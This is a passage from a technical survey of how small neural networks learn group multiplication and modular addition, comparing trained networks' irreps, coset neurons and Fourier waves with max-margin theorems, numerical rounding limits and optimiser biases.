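Chughtai and colleagues studied S5 in the most detail. Their main trained network had 119 neurons for the standard irrep, 7 for the sign irrep and 2 that were always off. The characters of these two irreps explained 85% of the variance in the output scores, and removing the other 15% did not change the loss. They concluded that the network looks up the matrices R(a) and R(b), multiplies them and takes the trace of their product with R(c)⁻¹.

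The irreps that networks learned varied from run to run. Over 50 random starts on S5, they learned the sign and standard irreps most often, usually with no others. The other irreps of dimensions 4 and 5 appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated this set-up for S5 and S6 and disputed the explanation. Its networks also concentrated on particular irreps, but apart from the sign, the paper found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. Instead, almost every neuron's input weights were nearly constant on the *cosets* of some subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the permutations that leave object 5 in place. Its cosets are equal-sized sets that divide up the whole group. In this example, each coset contains the permutations that send object 5 to one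 particular place.

A typical neuron in their account tests one fact about the product ab, such as whether it sends object 5 to place 1. The contributions from a and b cancel exactly when it does. Stander and colleagues checked this by altering trained networks for S5:

- Reversing the sign of the contributions from a alone reduced the accuracy to zero, while reversing both signs left it unchanged.
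- Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the average loss from about 2×10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻¹³. This makes sense if the neurons test for zero, since ReLU misses half of the cases in which the sum is not zero.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combined the two accounts. In the standard irrep of S5, the permutations move five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. For each pair of these points, t and t′, the networks contain a neuron with the lists

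u_a = t·R(a)y,  v_b = −y·R(b)t′,  w_c = −t·R(c)t′

up to scaling, where y is a fixed vector that all the neurons in the group share. The sum u_a + v_b is zero whenever ab moves t′ to t. Otherwise the neuron can activate, and it then lowers the scores of the answers that move t′ to t. The list u_a depends only on which point R(a) moves to t, so it is constant on cosets, and it also lies in the span of one irrep.

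Wu and colleagues tested this account by turning it into a program that proves a lower limit on a network's accuracy without checking every input pair. For 45% of their S5 networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% and ran three times faster than checking every pair. They could not get useful guarantees from either of the earlier accounts alone. The evidence is strong for that 45% but weaker for the rest, where the program guaranteed a lower accuracy.

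### Where the networks agree with the theorem

All three groups of researchers found neurons that use a single irrep, as the theorem predicts, although they trained ReLU networks under different conditions. The agreement goes further than the theorem's statement. Its proof shows that the best neurons have the form

u_a = x·R(a)y,  v_b = y·R(b)z,  w_c = x·R(c)z

for some vectors x, y and z, with all three lists of equal length. The neurons that Wu and colleagues found are of this form, with x = t and z = −t′.

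The dispute about cosets therefore does not count against the theorem, which restricts the weights but not how they are interpreted. Coset neurons can even be used to build the max-margin solution. If ReLU is replaced with squaring, one set of Wu and colleagues' neurons computes a multiple of y·R(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)y, and adding up such sets for d perpendicular vectors y gives the character. For the standard irrep of S5, this takes 100 neurons, compared with 128 in Morwani and colleagues' construction. However, the theorem also allows other choices of x and z, so it does not explain why trained networks tend to use cosets.

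McCracken and colleagues see something similar in modular addition. A cyclic group of prime order has no subgroups except the trivial one and itself, but a ReLU neuron that follows a wave is active on a block of residues that are close together when reordered by the neuron's frequency. McCracken and colleagues call these blocks approximate cosets.

### Where they do not

The missing irreps are a more serious discrepancy. A max-margin network for S5 uses all six non-trivial irreps and gives the largest share to the six-dimensional one, which never appeared in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs.

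This does not refute the theorem, because their networks don't meet several of its assumptions. They used ReLU, were trained on 40% of the table with ordinary weight decay, and had an extra layer of trainable embeddings between the one-hot inputs and the hidden neurons. McCracken and colleagues found that such embeddings greatly reduce the number of frequencies in modular addition, so they may well reduce the number of irreps too. When Morwani and colleagues trained quadratic networks on the full tables of S3 to S5 with the L2,3 penalty, larger irreps got more neurons, as predicted.

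A network also needs enough neurons to reach the largest margin. In a max-margin quadratic network, the neurons of each irrep have to multiply two d×d matrices using one multiplication per neuron. This is known to take at least 2d²−1 multiplications, which adds up to at least 232 neurons for S5. Chughtai and colleagues' main network had 128, so it could not have reached the largest margin even with quadratic activations instead of ReLU.

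The loss in margin from leaving out irreps can also be quite small. These are the largest margins that a quadratic network for S5 can reach with only some of the irreps:

| Irreps in the network | Share of γ* |
|---|---|
| Standard | 55% |
| Sign and standard | 78% |
| Standard multiplied by sign | 83% |
| All except the six-dimensional one | 97% |
| All six | 100% |

In S5, a network could be trained to a margin within 3% of the maximum, γ*, without using the six-dimensional irrep. A margin close to γ* is therefore weak evidence that a network contains all the predicted features.

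The choice between the two four-dimensional irreps is harder to explain by architecture. Chughtai and colleagues note that the standard irrep multiplied by the sign performs better than the standard irrep for the same total weight norm, yet their networks learned the standard irrep more often. The table shows the same ranking for the quadratic network. If training always found the most efficient weights, it would not favor the standard irrep. Networks usually also learned the sign irrep early in training, which narrows the gap in margin, but sign and standard together still have a smaller margin than the other four-dimensional irrep alone.

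### An open problem about which irreps are learned

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians to work on such questions, lists the choice of irreps as open problem MAIS-05. The problem fixes a finite group and a network with one hidden layer of a given width. The weights start from a normal distribution and follow gradient flow on the cross-entropy with ordinary weight decay. The irreps visible in the trained network's outputs are then a random subset of all the irreps. The problem is to find the probability of each subset as a function of the width and the strength of the weight decay.

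Levine proposes Chughtai and colleagues' counts as data that a solution would have to explain. In these data, varying the width from 32 to 256 hidden neurons had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned. Some small networks dropped the sign irrep late in training and replaced it with one of higher dimension.

The max-margin theorem answers a related question for S5. All six non-trivial irreps appear with probability 1 if the network is quadratic and wide enough, the L2,3 penalty tends to zero, and training on the full table always finds the global minimum. Levine's problem uses the L2 norm, keeps the weight decay at a fixed strength and does not assume that training finds the global minimum. Its answer may then depend on which irreps are larger in the random starting weights and how fast each one grows, and a certificate contains no information about either.

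## How close do trained networks come on the full table?

Morwani and colleagues tested their theorems under the conditions the proofs assume: a polynomial activation, a penalty on the matching norm and every input in the training set. They used plain gradient descent except on S5, where each step used a batch of 1,000 of the 14,400 pairs.

| Task | Neurons (number the theorem asks for) | Steps | Penalty strength λ | Learning rate |
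|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 71 | 500 (280) | 40,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.05, rising to 51.2 |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 10 | 40 (8) | 30,000 | 10⁻³ | 0.1 |
| S3 | 30 (18) | 50,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.05, rising to 1,638.4 |
| S4 | 200 (126) | 50,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.05, rising to 1,638.4 |
| S5 | 2,000 (1,190) | 75,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.05, rising to 12.8 |

The paper describes the parity network as quartic, with the activation x⁴, in a figure caption, but as quadratic in the list of settings. It must have been quartic. The penalty was on the L2,5 norm, which matches a network of degree 5. A quadratic network also could not have approached a positive margin, because it cannot classify all the inputs of a four-bit parity correctly.

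### What the runs showed

In all five runs, the normalized margin rose towards the predicted maximum. Edelman and colleagues show the same for addition modulo 23.

For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues also measured the share of the power in a neuron's input list (the sum of its squared wave strengths) at its strongest frequency. This share varied widely between neurons at the start of training. By the end it was almost exactly 1 for every neuron, compared with about 0.9 in a ReLU run with the L2 penalty. The neurons were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies, with about 14 neurons per frequency. In the group runs, every neuron ended with its power in a single irrep, and larger irreps had more neurons.

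These results agree with the theorems, but Morwani and colleagues only plot them, without giving numbers for the final margins or the spread over random starts. The exact margins matter because a network can come close to γ* without using every frequency. For p=71, a network that omits one of the 35 frequencies can still reach 98.6% of γ* if the other 34 divide the total cubed norm optimally, so only a gap of less than 1.4% would show that every frequency is present. The number of neurons per frequency is better evidence of this.

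They also did not report two quantities that the theory predicts. One is the phase relation φ_u + φ_v = φ_w, though a margin very close to γ* would imply that it nearly holds. The other is each frequency's share of the total cubed norm, which must be the same for every frequency in a max-margin network. Having the same number of neurons for each frequency does not guarantee equal shares, because the neurons can differ in size.

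### Why the approach is slow

Without a penalty, the loss reaches zero only as the weights grow to infinity, and they grow very slowly. Lyu and Li derived the rates in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Let T be the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. For a network of degree ν, once the loss is below their threshold,

- the weight norm grows in proportion to (log T)^(1/ν)
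- the loss falls in proportion to 1/(T (log T)^(2−2/ν))

In the quadratic network, the norm therefore grows like the cube root of log T. The margin before normalisation scales with the cube of the norm, so it grows like log T, and doubling it requires squaring T.

A large margin matters because training lowers the loss, which depends on all the examples, and not only on the one with the smallest margin. If the loss has N terms and the smallest margin before normalisation is q, the smoothed ("soft") margin in Lyu and Li's theorem falls short of the true ("hard") margin by at most a fraction

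(log N) / q

of the hard margin. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use the same kind of bound for margins in other norms, and they too prove convergence only to KKT points.

With cross-entropy, N is the number of wrong classes summed over all examples. For addition modulo 71, N is 5,041 × 70 = 352,870, and log N is 12.8. At a margin of 100, the soft and hard margins could differ by 13%. To guarantee a difference of at most 1%, the margin must be almost 1,280, where the loss is about 10⁻⁵⁵³.

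The weights may still be changing direction even when the soft and hard margins agree. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. When the loss reached 10⁻¹²⁰, the two margins were within 5% of each other by the bound above, but the normalized margin then grew by a factor of 2.6 as the loss fell to 10⁻⁸⁸².

Lyu and Li reached such small losses by raising the learning rate roughly in proportion to 1/L, which offsets the shrinking gradient. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalized margin after 10,000 passes through the data was about 15% as large. Morwani and colleagues raised the learning rate for the same reason but on a fixed schedule, doubling it every 1,000 steps until step 10,000 for p=71. This gives T ≈ 1.6 million over the whole run, which would take 32 million steps at the original rate of 0.05.

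### How rounding can stop late training

A higher learning rate does not help if the computer rounds the gradient to zero. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure Softmax Collapse. To find the probability of the correct class, a program usually shifts the scores so that the highest is 0, then adds up their exponentials. The correct class contributes 1 and the wrong classes contribute small numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. When the wrong classes contribute this little, the computed probability is 1, and the loss and the gradient for the correct class's score are both 0.

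Prieto and colleagues observed this in networks with two hidden layers trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. Accuracy on held-out pairs stopped improving when the collapse began, which happened later in 64-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic. Setting the gradient for the correct class to zero by hand had much the same effect, which is good evidence that rounding was the cause.

They also found that once a network has fitted its training data, the gradient points largely in the direction that scales up all the scores. Scaling lowers the loss but leaves the normalized margin unchanged. Training can therefore use up the available numerical precision mostly by scaling up the scores, before the weights have turned far towards a larger normalized margin.

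In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculated the log-odds of the correct class at which the collapse begins. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of that class's probability to the total probability of the wrong classes. The threshold is about 5.5 in bf16, a common 16-bit format, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. If all 70 wrong classes tie, as they do in a max-margin network for p=71, the margin exceeds the log-odds by log 70, or 4.2, so the thresholds correspond to margins of 9.8, 20.9 and 41.0. At a margin of 41.0, the bound on the difference between the soft and hard margins is still 31%.

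Past the threshold, the gradients for the wrong scores remain positive, so the gradients no longer add up to zero. Barron and colleagues propose a fix that never adds the small numbers to 1 and computes the correct score's gradient as minus the sum of the others. This stays accurate up to log-odds of about 88. Lyu and Li needed a different method for losses as small as 10⁻⁸⁸². They computed the loss relative to its value after the previous pass, so the computer never had to store the tiny number.

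With the fix, Barron and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 31 with AdamW and weight decay. The log-odds passed the 32-bit threshold smoothly but levelled off near 18. AdamW adds a small constant ε to the denominator of each step to avoid dividing by zero. The log-odds stopped near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε = 10⁻⁸. When they varied ε, the plateau moved as predicted. Without weight decay, the log-odds kept rising. A margin may therefore stop growing because of the optimiser's settings rather than a limit of the network.

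### Weight decay need not vanish for modular addition

Wei and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the minimiser approaches the maximum margin as λ goes to zero, while every experiment uses a fixed λ. For modular addition with an L2,3 penalty, however, the minimiser is exactly a max-margin solution at any λ small enough for the best network to have non-zero weights.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Let S be the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons (the total cubed norm), and assume the network is wide enough for the theorem to apply.

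1. On one pair, let m_c be the correct score minus the score of the wrong class c. The cross-entropy is log(1 + Σ exp(−m_c)), summed over the p−1 wrong classes. Because the exponential is convex, this is at least log(1 + (p−1) exp(−m)), where m is the average of the m_c.
2. The function log(1 + (p−1) exp(−m)) is itself convex in m. Its average over all pairs is therefore at least its value at the average of m.
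3. That average is the average class-weighted margin with equal weights, which the certificate showed to be at most γ*S.

The mean cross-entropy of any network is therefore at least

log(1 + (p−1) exp(−γ*S))

Equality requires all the wrong scores to tie on each pair, all pairs to have the same margin and all neurons to be best neurons. These are exactly the conditions for a max-margin network. So the max-margin networks have the lowest cross-entropy among networks with the same L2,3 norm. If a penalty depends only on this norm, it determines how large the best network is, but that network is still max-margin.

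If the penalty is λS, the best size S minimizes the lower bound plus λS. This sum is convex in S and is smallest when the total probability of the wrong answers equals λ/γ*. For p=71 and λ = 10⁻⁴, that probability is 0.217, so the correct answer has a probability of 0.78 and the margin is 5.5. If λ were above 4.5×10⁻⁴, the best network would have all its weights equal to zero.

These numbers depend on the exponent of the penalty. Morwani and colleagues write it as λ‖θ‖^r and do not state r for their runs. In their own account of the work, Edelman and colleagues define the L2,3 norm as the sum of the cubed lengths, without the cube root. This suggests that the penalty was λS, or r = 3. On the other hand, the reason given for raising the learning rate was that the gradient falls exponentially, which fits poorly with a run that ends with 22% of the probability on wrong answers. The possibilities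 for λ = 10⁻⁴ are:

| Exponent r | L2,3 norm of the best network | Margin | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.9 | 5.5 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 27.4 | 9.5 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 31.0 | 13.7 | 0.9999 |

All three rows describe the same weights up to scale, so the predicted features do not depend on r.

Lyu and Li's theorem does not apply to the optimum for r = 3. The theorem requires a total loss below log 2, an average of 1.4×10⁻⁴ per pair, and the average cross-entropy at this optimum is 0.24. A network can thus have exactly the max-margin features while its loss is still far too high for the theory of late training to apply.

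The calculation also bounds the average class-weighted margin of networks that don't quite reach the minimum loss. With r = 3, the lowest total loss is 1.44. A network within 9% of this must have an average margin of at least 90% of γ*, and one at twice the minimum must have at least 42%. In the second case, the general theorem of Wei and colleagues guarantees only a twentieth of the maximum, but it applies to the smallest margin instead of the average.

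The memorising network's largest normalized margin is 7.6×10⁻⁵, which is less than λ. However the network is scaled, the penalty adds more to its total loss than the better scores remove, so a network with all its weights at zero has a lower total loss.

### Why the argument fails for some groups

The same calculation works for parity, which has only one wrong class. It fails for S3, S4 and S5 because their certificates bound an average of the m_c that weights the wrong answers unequally, while cross-entropy weights them equally.

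In S3, a wrong answer that is off by a swap has weight 0.150 and one that is off by a three-cycle has weight 0.275. Let m_c be the correct answer's lead over wrong answer c. For a given weighted average of these leads, the sum of exp(−m_c) is smallest when each exp(−m_c) is proportional to the weight of c. The lead over a swap error is then larger than the lead over a three-cycle error by log(0.275/0.150), or about 0.60. A max-margin network would have equal leads. Cross-entropy favours the unequal ones because every wrong answer contributes to the loss, not only the closest one, and a lead over a swap error takes less weight norm.

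As a result, the best S3 network has a margin of γ*S − 0.27 instead of γ*S. The difference of 0.27 stays fixed as S grows, so it becomes negligible when λ goes to zero, as the general theorem requires. At a fixed λ, some of it remains. If the penalty is λS (or λ times the sum of fifth powers for parity), the best possible networks for the five runs are:

| Task | Margin | Probability of the correct answer | Normalized margin as a share of γ* |
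|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 71 | 5.5 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Parity | 6.4 | 0.998 | 100% |
| S3 | 13.7 | above 0.9999 | 98% |
| S4 | 12.3 | above 0.9999 | 95% |
| S5 | 6.4 | 0.93 | 93% |

The log-odds of the correct answer are at most 12.4 in every row, so 32-bit rounding should not have stopped these runs unless the penalty used a lower exponent.

For S5, the features change as well as the margin. The best network at λ = 10⁻⁵ leaves out the six-dimensional irrep, which accounts for a third of the total cubed norm in a max-margin network. Adding a small neuron of this irrep would lower the loss by only 96% as much as it would raise the penalty. The best network includes this irrep only when λ is below about 4×10⁻⁸.

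This doesn't necessarily conflict with the trained S5 network, in which larger irreps had more neurons. If r was 1, the six-dimensional irrep would be part of the best network at λ = 10⁻⁵. If r was 3, that irrep's neurons could have been shrinking slowly when training stopped, and the count would include them even if they were small. The final margin and each irrep's share of the cubed norm would help distinguish these cases.

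### Does training find the global optimum?

For modular addition, the only gap the calculation leaves between the theorem and a trained network is that gradient descent might stop at a point other than the global minimum of the penalised loss. One such point is the best network that uses only 34 of the 35 frequencies, with all its remaining neurons set to zero. A neuron at zero has no gradient, and the gradients of the other neurons contain only their own frequencies, so gradient descent that starts there never adds the missing frequency.

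This example is unstable when r = 3. If adding a small neuron of the missing frequency made the objective worse, the certificate argument would prove that the network without this frequency was already optimal, which is false because every optimum uses all the frequencies. So a small neuron with suitable phases grows, but its relative growth rate is proportional to its size, so a very small neuron can take a long time to have any effect.

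Small starting weights create another risk. When all the scores are near zero and the penalty is λS with λ = 10⁻⁴, a neuron grows only if its average margin is above 22% of the best neuron's. A neuron with its weight spread evenly over 35 frequencies reaches at most 17%, even with perfect phases, so it has to concentrate on fewer frequencies before the penalty makes it negligible. If the weights are small enough, the penalty with r = 1 or 2 outweighs any gain, and all the neurons shrink to zero.

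The margin plots for p=23 and p=71 indicate that gradient descent came close to a global optimum in these runs. They are direct evidence because only a global optimum has a normalized margin of exactly γ*. Without the final margins or results from repeated random starts, the plots do not show how close gradient descent came or how reliably it gets that close.

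## Do the predictions survive ordinary weight decay, other activations and other optimisers?

The theorem for modular addition assumes neurons that square their input and a penalty on the L2,3 norm. Most of the networks in which researchers first found waves instead used ReLU, ordinary weight decay and usually Adam or AdamW. Each of these differences can change which network has the largest margin, and some also change the features.

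### What the L2 norm changes

The certificate requires the norm's second exponent to equal the network's degree. The L2 norm, which ordinary weight decay penalises, has a second exponent of 2, so the condition holds for the one-hidden-layer ReLU network (degree 2) but not for the quadratic network (degree 3).

In a quadratic network, the L2 norm favours fewer neurons. If m neurons all have length s, the cube of the L2,3 norm is ms³ and the cube of the L2 norm is m^(3/2)s³. The L2-normalized margin is therefore the L2,3-normalized margin divided by √m. Every frequency needs several neurons to cancel its unwanted waves, so an extra frequency raises the L2-normalized margin only if it widens the gap between right and wrong answers enough to outweigh the increase in √m.

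Take networks that use K frequencies equally, with the eight neurons per frequency of Morwani and colleagues' construction. Let δ be 1 minus the largest average of cos(2πkd/p) over the K frequencies, where d runs through the possible errors from 1 to p−1. The L2,3 margin of such a network is proportional to δ, and its L2 margin is proportional to δ/√K. For p=13, the best choices are:

| K | Best frequencies | δ (for L2,3) | δ/√K (for L2) |
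|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 1 and 5 | 0.656 | 0.464 |
| 3 | 1, 3 and 4 | 0.783 | 0.452 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 0.849 | 0.425 |
| 5 | any five | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| 6 | all | 1.083 | 0.442 |

All six frequencies together win easily under L2,3, as the theorem requires, but under L2, frequencies 1 and 5 alone beat all six by about 5%. Where the table lists particular frequencies, some other sets do equally well.

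The difference grows with the modulus. For p=113, using all 56 frequencies gives δ/√K = 0.135. The five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer give 0.216, 60% more, although their L2,3 margin would be less than half the maximum. A transformer is not a quadratic network, so this comparison does not explain why it learned those frequencies.

These figures compare only networks of one form, so they do not establish the L2 optimum. A network with unequal shares, fewer neurons per frequency or neurons that mix frequencies might do better than any in the table.

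### ReLU and the shape of the waves

For a ReLU network without biases, the L2 norm has the right exponent, and much of the proof carries over. The argument starts with a neuron of length 1 that has the largest average class-weighted margin, whatever its shape. It then adds a copy for every way of shifting a and b and multiplying all residues by the same non-zero factor, with c adjusted to match. If p is prime, these copies together treat all pairs and all errors alike, so every pair has the same margin and all the wrong answers tie. This completes a certificate, so in a wide enough ReLU network with the largest L2 margin, every neuron with non-zero weights must have the largest average class-weighted margin possible for its length.

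The best neuron, however, is no longer a pure cosine wave. Suppose u_a is positive and v_b is negative. If both lists are cosines, the neuron is active whenever u_a is larger in magnitude, and its output then tends to lower the correct answer's score. Square waves avoid this because they take only one positive value and its negative, so u_a and v_b cancel and the neuron stays inactive.

For large p, a neuron with square-wave inputs and a cosine output has an average margin 6% above that of a neuron of the same length with cosines throughout. An input shape between the two does better still. If the output is a cosine, and each input list is symmetric about its peak and changes sign where a cosine would, the best input list is flat over the middle 74% of each half-wave and falls away only near the sign changes. This neuron's average margin is 10% above the cosine neuron's, though neurons that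 don't meet these conditions may do better.

The flat-topped wave has 92% of its power at its main frequency, compared with 81% for a perfect square wave. The 92% figure is close to the 90% that Morwani and colleagues measured in their ReLU network with an L2 penalty. The network's other 10%, which lies at other frequencies, may therefore be part of the max-margin solution for ReLU rather than a sign of unfinished training.

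*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found waves of this shape in networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, which learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the table with AdamW. In all 15 runs, most neurons had input weights close to one of two values, with intermediate values only near the sign changes. Removing the other neurons changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points on average.

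The theorem's other predictions held up well. Each periodic neuron had the same main frequency in its two input lists and its output list, and the phases satisfied φ_u + φ_v = φ_w almost exactly. The frequencies were spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48.

Swaroop explains the square waves by accuracy instead of margins. The paper builds networks by hand with random phases and cosine outputs, and compares the two kinds of input list:

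| Neurons | ReLU, cosine inputs | ReLU, square inputs | Quadratic, cosine inputs | Quadratic, square inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% | 95.6% | 80.2% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 99.97% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |

Square inputs give higher accuracy with ReLU, and cosine inputs give higher accuracy with squaring. The two explanations are compatible because both depend on how much of a neuron's activity goes to the wrong answers.

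Networks can work without the squared activation used in the theorem. He and colleagues trained networks with ReLU and then replaced the activation without further training. The networks kept working with other functions that have an even part, meaning a part that stays the same when the input changes sign. Accuracy fell almost to zero with x or x³, which have no even part. ReLU is half the sum of x and |x|, and only the even part, |x|, can combine the two inputs.

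#### A single neuron

The certificate describes whole networks at their optimum, but a ReLU neuron trained alone can end up with no preferred frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves this for training on the full addition table with cross-entropy and no weight decay, for any prime p of at least 5.

In the simplest case, the neuron starts active on only one pair, and its output weight for the correct answer is lower than the others. Gradient flow reduces the neuron's activity to zero in finite time, before it can correct the output weights, and the neuron then stays frozen. Apart from their constant parts, its weights have equal power at all (p−1)/2 frequencies. Small changes to the starting weights lead to a similar result, so normally distributed starting weights produce it with positive probability. In a second case,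 the neuron stays active forever but memorises one entry of the table.

Memana notes that this does not contradict the theorem, because a single neuron is far below the width of 4(p−1). A single neuron cannot solve the task, and its loss never approaches zero, so the theorems about late training do not apply either. But the result does show that training does not necessarily turn each ReLU neuron into a wave.

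#### Smooth activations and the strength of the decay

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It is not homogeneous, so the margin theorems described earlier do not cover it. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained GELU networks with L2 weight decay on 80% of an addition table, after giving a tenth of the training pairs random labels. The result depended heavily on the strength of the decay:

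| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all the training labels, 0% accuracy on unseen pairs |
| 0.0001 | Fits nearly all the training labels and generalises |
| 0.0005 | Generalises and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | Fails to learn |

Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had much of their power at one frequency. The paper describes weight decay as a survival threshold, which a neuron crosses only if one of its frequencies grows fast enough. Single-frequency neurons can therefore appear without homogeneity, but in these runs they did so only within a fairly narrow range of decay strengths.

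### Embeddings and depth reduce the number of frequencies

Trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs use nearly all of the roughly n/2 frequencies, where n is the modulus, as a max-margin network would. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with trainable embeddings or more depth use only order log n frequencies, a clear departure from the theorem. This result held for moduli spanning several orders of magnitude.

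They also proved that so few frequencies are enough for a clear lead. Suppose a network adds up equally strong cosines of m randomly chosen frequencies, and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2−2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Then, with probability at least ρ, the correct score is more than δm above every wrong score. Here δ is the lead per frequency, as in the table for p=13. For n=113 and δ = ρ = ½, the right-hand side is 11.3, so 12 of the 56 available frequencies are enough. Doubling the modulus adds fewer than two to this number.

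The bound shows that a few frequencies suffice, but it doesn't explain why training would produce networks that use only a few. McCracken and colleagues rarely saw networks that relied on a single frequency, and they say they do not know why embeddings or depth cause the change.

Weight decay on the embedding may be part of the reason. With an embedding, the neurons' input weights form a matrix that is the product of two trained matrices. The smallest total squared weight of two matrices with a given product is twice the sum of the product's singular values, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Each frequency takes up two directions, one for its sine and one for its cosine. If K frequencies share a fixed amount of power equally, this sum grows like √K.

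For a ReLU network made of cosine neurons, the L2 margin is then proportional to δ/√K, the same trade-off as in the quadratic network above. Without the embedding, the margin is proportional to δ alone, and using all the frequencies makes it largest. McCracken and colleagues observed a change in the same direction. The calculation does not cover extra hidden layers, where ReLU comes between the two matrices. It also assumes that training approaches the largest margin, which is itself in question.

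In narrow networks with one hidden layer, some neurons had a second, weaker frequency, and these neurons became rarer as the width increased. When the modulus was 66, networks of every architecture preferred frequencies that share a factor with 66. The max-margin theorem does not predict this preference, since it covers only prime moduli and gives all frequencies equal shares.

### Which margin does each optimiser favour?

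Even without weight decay, the choice of optimiser affects which norm matters. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) studies steepest descent, a family of methods that move in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given size. The methods differ in how they measure that size. Using the L2 norm gives ordinary gradient descent. The ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single weight, gives sign descent, where every weight changes by the same amount.

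They extended Lyu and Li's theorem from gradient descent to all of these methods. Each method's own norm replaces L2 in both the smoothed margin and the KKT conditions. The result covers cross-entropy with several classes and ReLU networks without biases. It assumes infinitely small steps and no momentum (the running average of past gradients that most practical optimisers use).

Gronich and Vardi added momentum. Their analysis includes Muon, a recent optimiser that replaces the update to each weight matrix with one that has all its singular values equal. The two papers together give these norms:

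| Optimiser | Norm that defines the margin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | L2 |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of the absolute weights (ℓ1) |
| Sign descent, with or without momentum, and Adam without its constant ε | Largest absolute weight (ℓ∞) |
| Muon | Largest singular value of any weight matrix (spectral norm) |

None of these is the L2,3 norm. Gronich and Vardi also need stronger assumptions than Tsilivis and colleagues. The network must be smooth as well as homogeneous, there can be only two classes, the learning rate must decay suitably, and the direction of the weights must converge to one with a positive margin. The quadratic network for modular addition is smooth and homogeneous, but the task has p classes. The parity network meets the conditions on the model and the number of classes.

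The margin predicted for Adam also depends on whether the analysis includes ε. If ε is included, it eventually outweighs the shrinking gradients in the denominator, and Adam then behaves like gradient descent. An earlier theorem for that case gives the L2 margin. Gronich and Vardi leave ε out because it usually has little effect during practical training.

AdamW has no margin of this kind, because its weight decay stops the weights from growing without limit. Gronich and Vardi cite Xie and Li, who showed that AdamW's limit points are instead KKT points of the problem of minimising the loss while keeping the largest absolute weight below a bound. The bound is about 1/λ, because a step raises a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, while decay shrinks it by the learning rate times λ times the weight.

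#### What the ℓ∞ norm would do to the waves

A limit on the largest weight favours lists in which every weight is at the limit, such as square waves. In a quadratic neuron, three square waves give twice the average margin of three cosines with the same largest weight, so the preference for square waves under the ℓ∞ norm does not depend on ReLU.

This is another possible explanation for the waves that Swaroop found, since Swaroop trained those networks with AdamW. Two details count against it. Swaroop used λ = 1, so the bound would be about 1, but the input weights were typically only about 0.45 in size. And the ReLU network of Morwani and colleagues had a similar share of power at one frequency, though they trained it using gradient descent with an L2 penalty. Neither is decisive, because AdamW can influence the weights long before they reach the bound. The shape of the output lists would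 be better evidence, because a limit on the largest weight favours square waves there too, while the L2 norm favours something close to a cosine.

#### Sparse and dense solutions

The norm can also determine how many neurons a network uses. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied mirror flow, in which the gradient acts on a transformed version of the weights. Networks trained with a transformation that leads to KKT points for the ℓ1 margin used few neurons, while those trained with one that leads to the ℓ3 margin used many. The experiments covered synthetic data and standard vision tasks, but not modular addition.

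They also found that different transformations can have the same limiting margin problem but approach it at very different speeds, some exponentially more slowly than others. An optimiser's limiting norm is therefore not enough to predict which features a network will have learned after a realistic training run.

### Muon, AdamW and other learning rules in practice

*The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the table. When the networks first reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs, the largest singular value was 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. One would expect a smaller value with Muon if it favours a small spectral norm.

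The frequencies also differed. Wang used the inverse participation ratio to measure how concentrated the embedding's power was. This ratio is the sum of the squares of each frequency's share of the power, and it would be 0.021 if all 48 frequencies had equal power.

| Optimiser | Concentration of the embedding's power |
|---|---|
| Muon | 0.022 |
| Muon without its extra scaling factor | 0.025 |
| The same, with only rough equalising of singular values | 0.069 |
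| AdamW | 0.085 |

AdamW's value matches that of about 12 equally strong frequencies, while Muon's is close to the minimum. Both optimisers changed the embedding by about the same relative amount, so Muon did not just leave the random starting weights in place.

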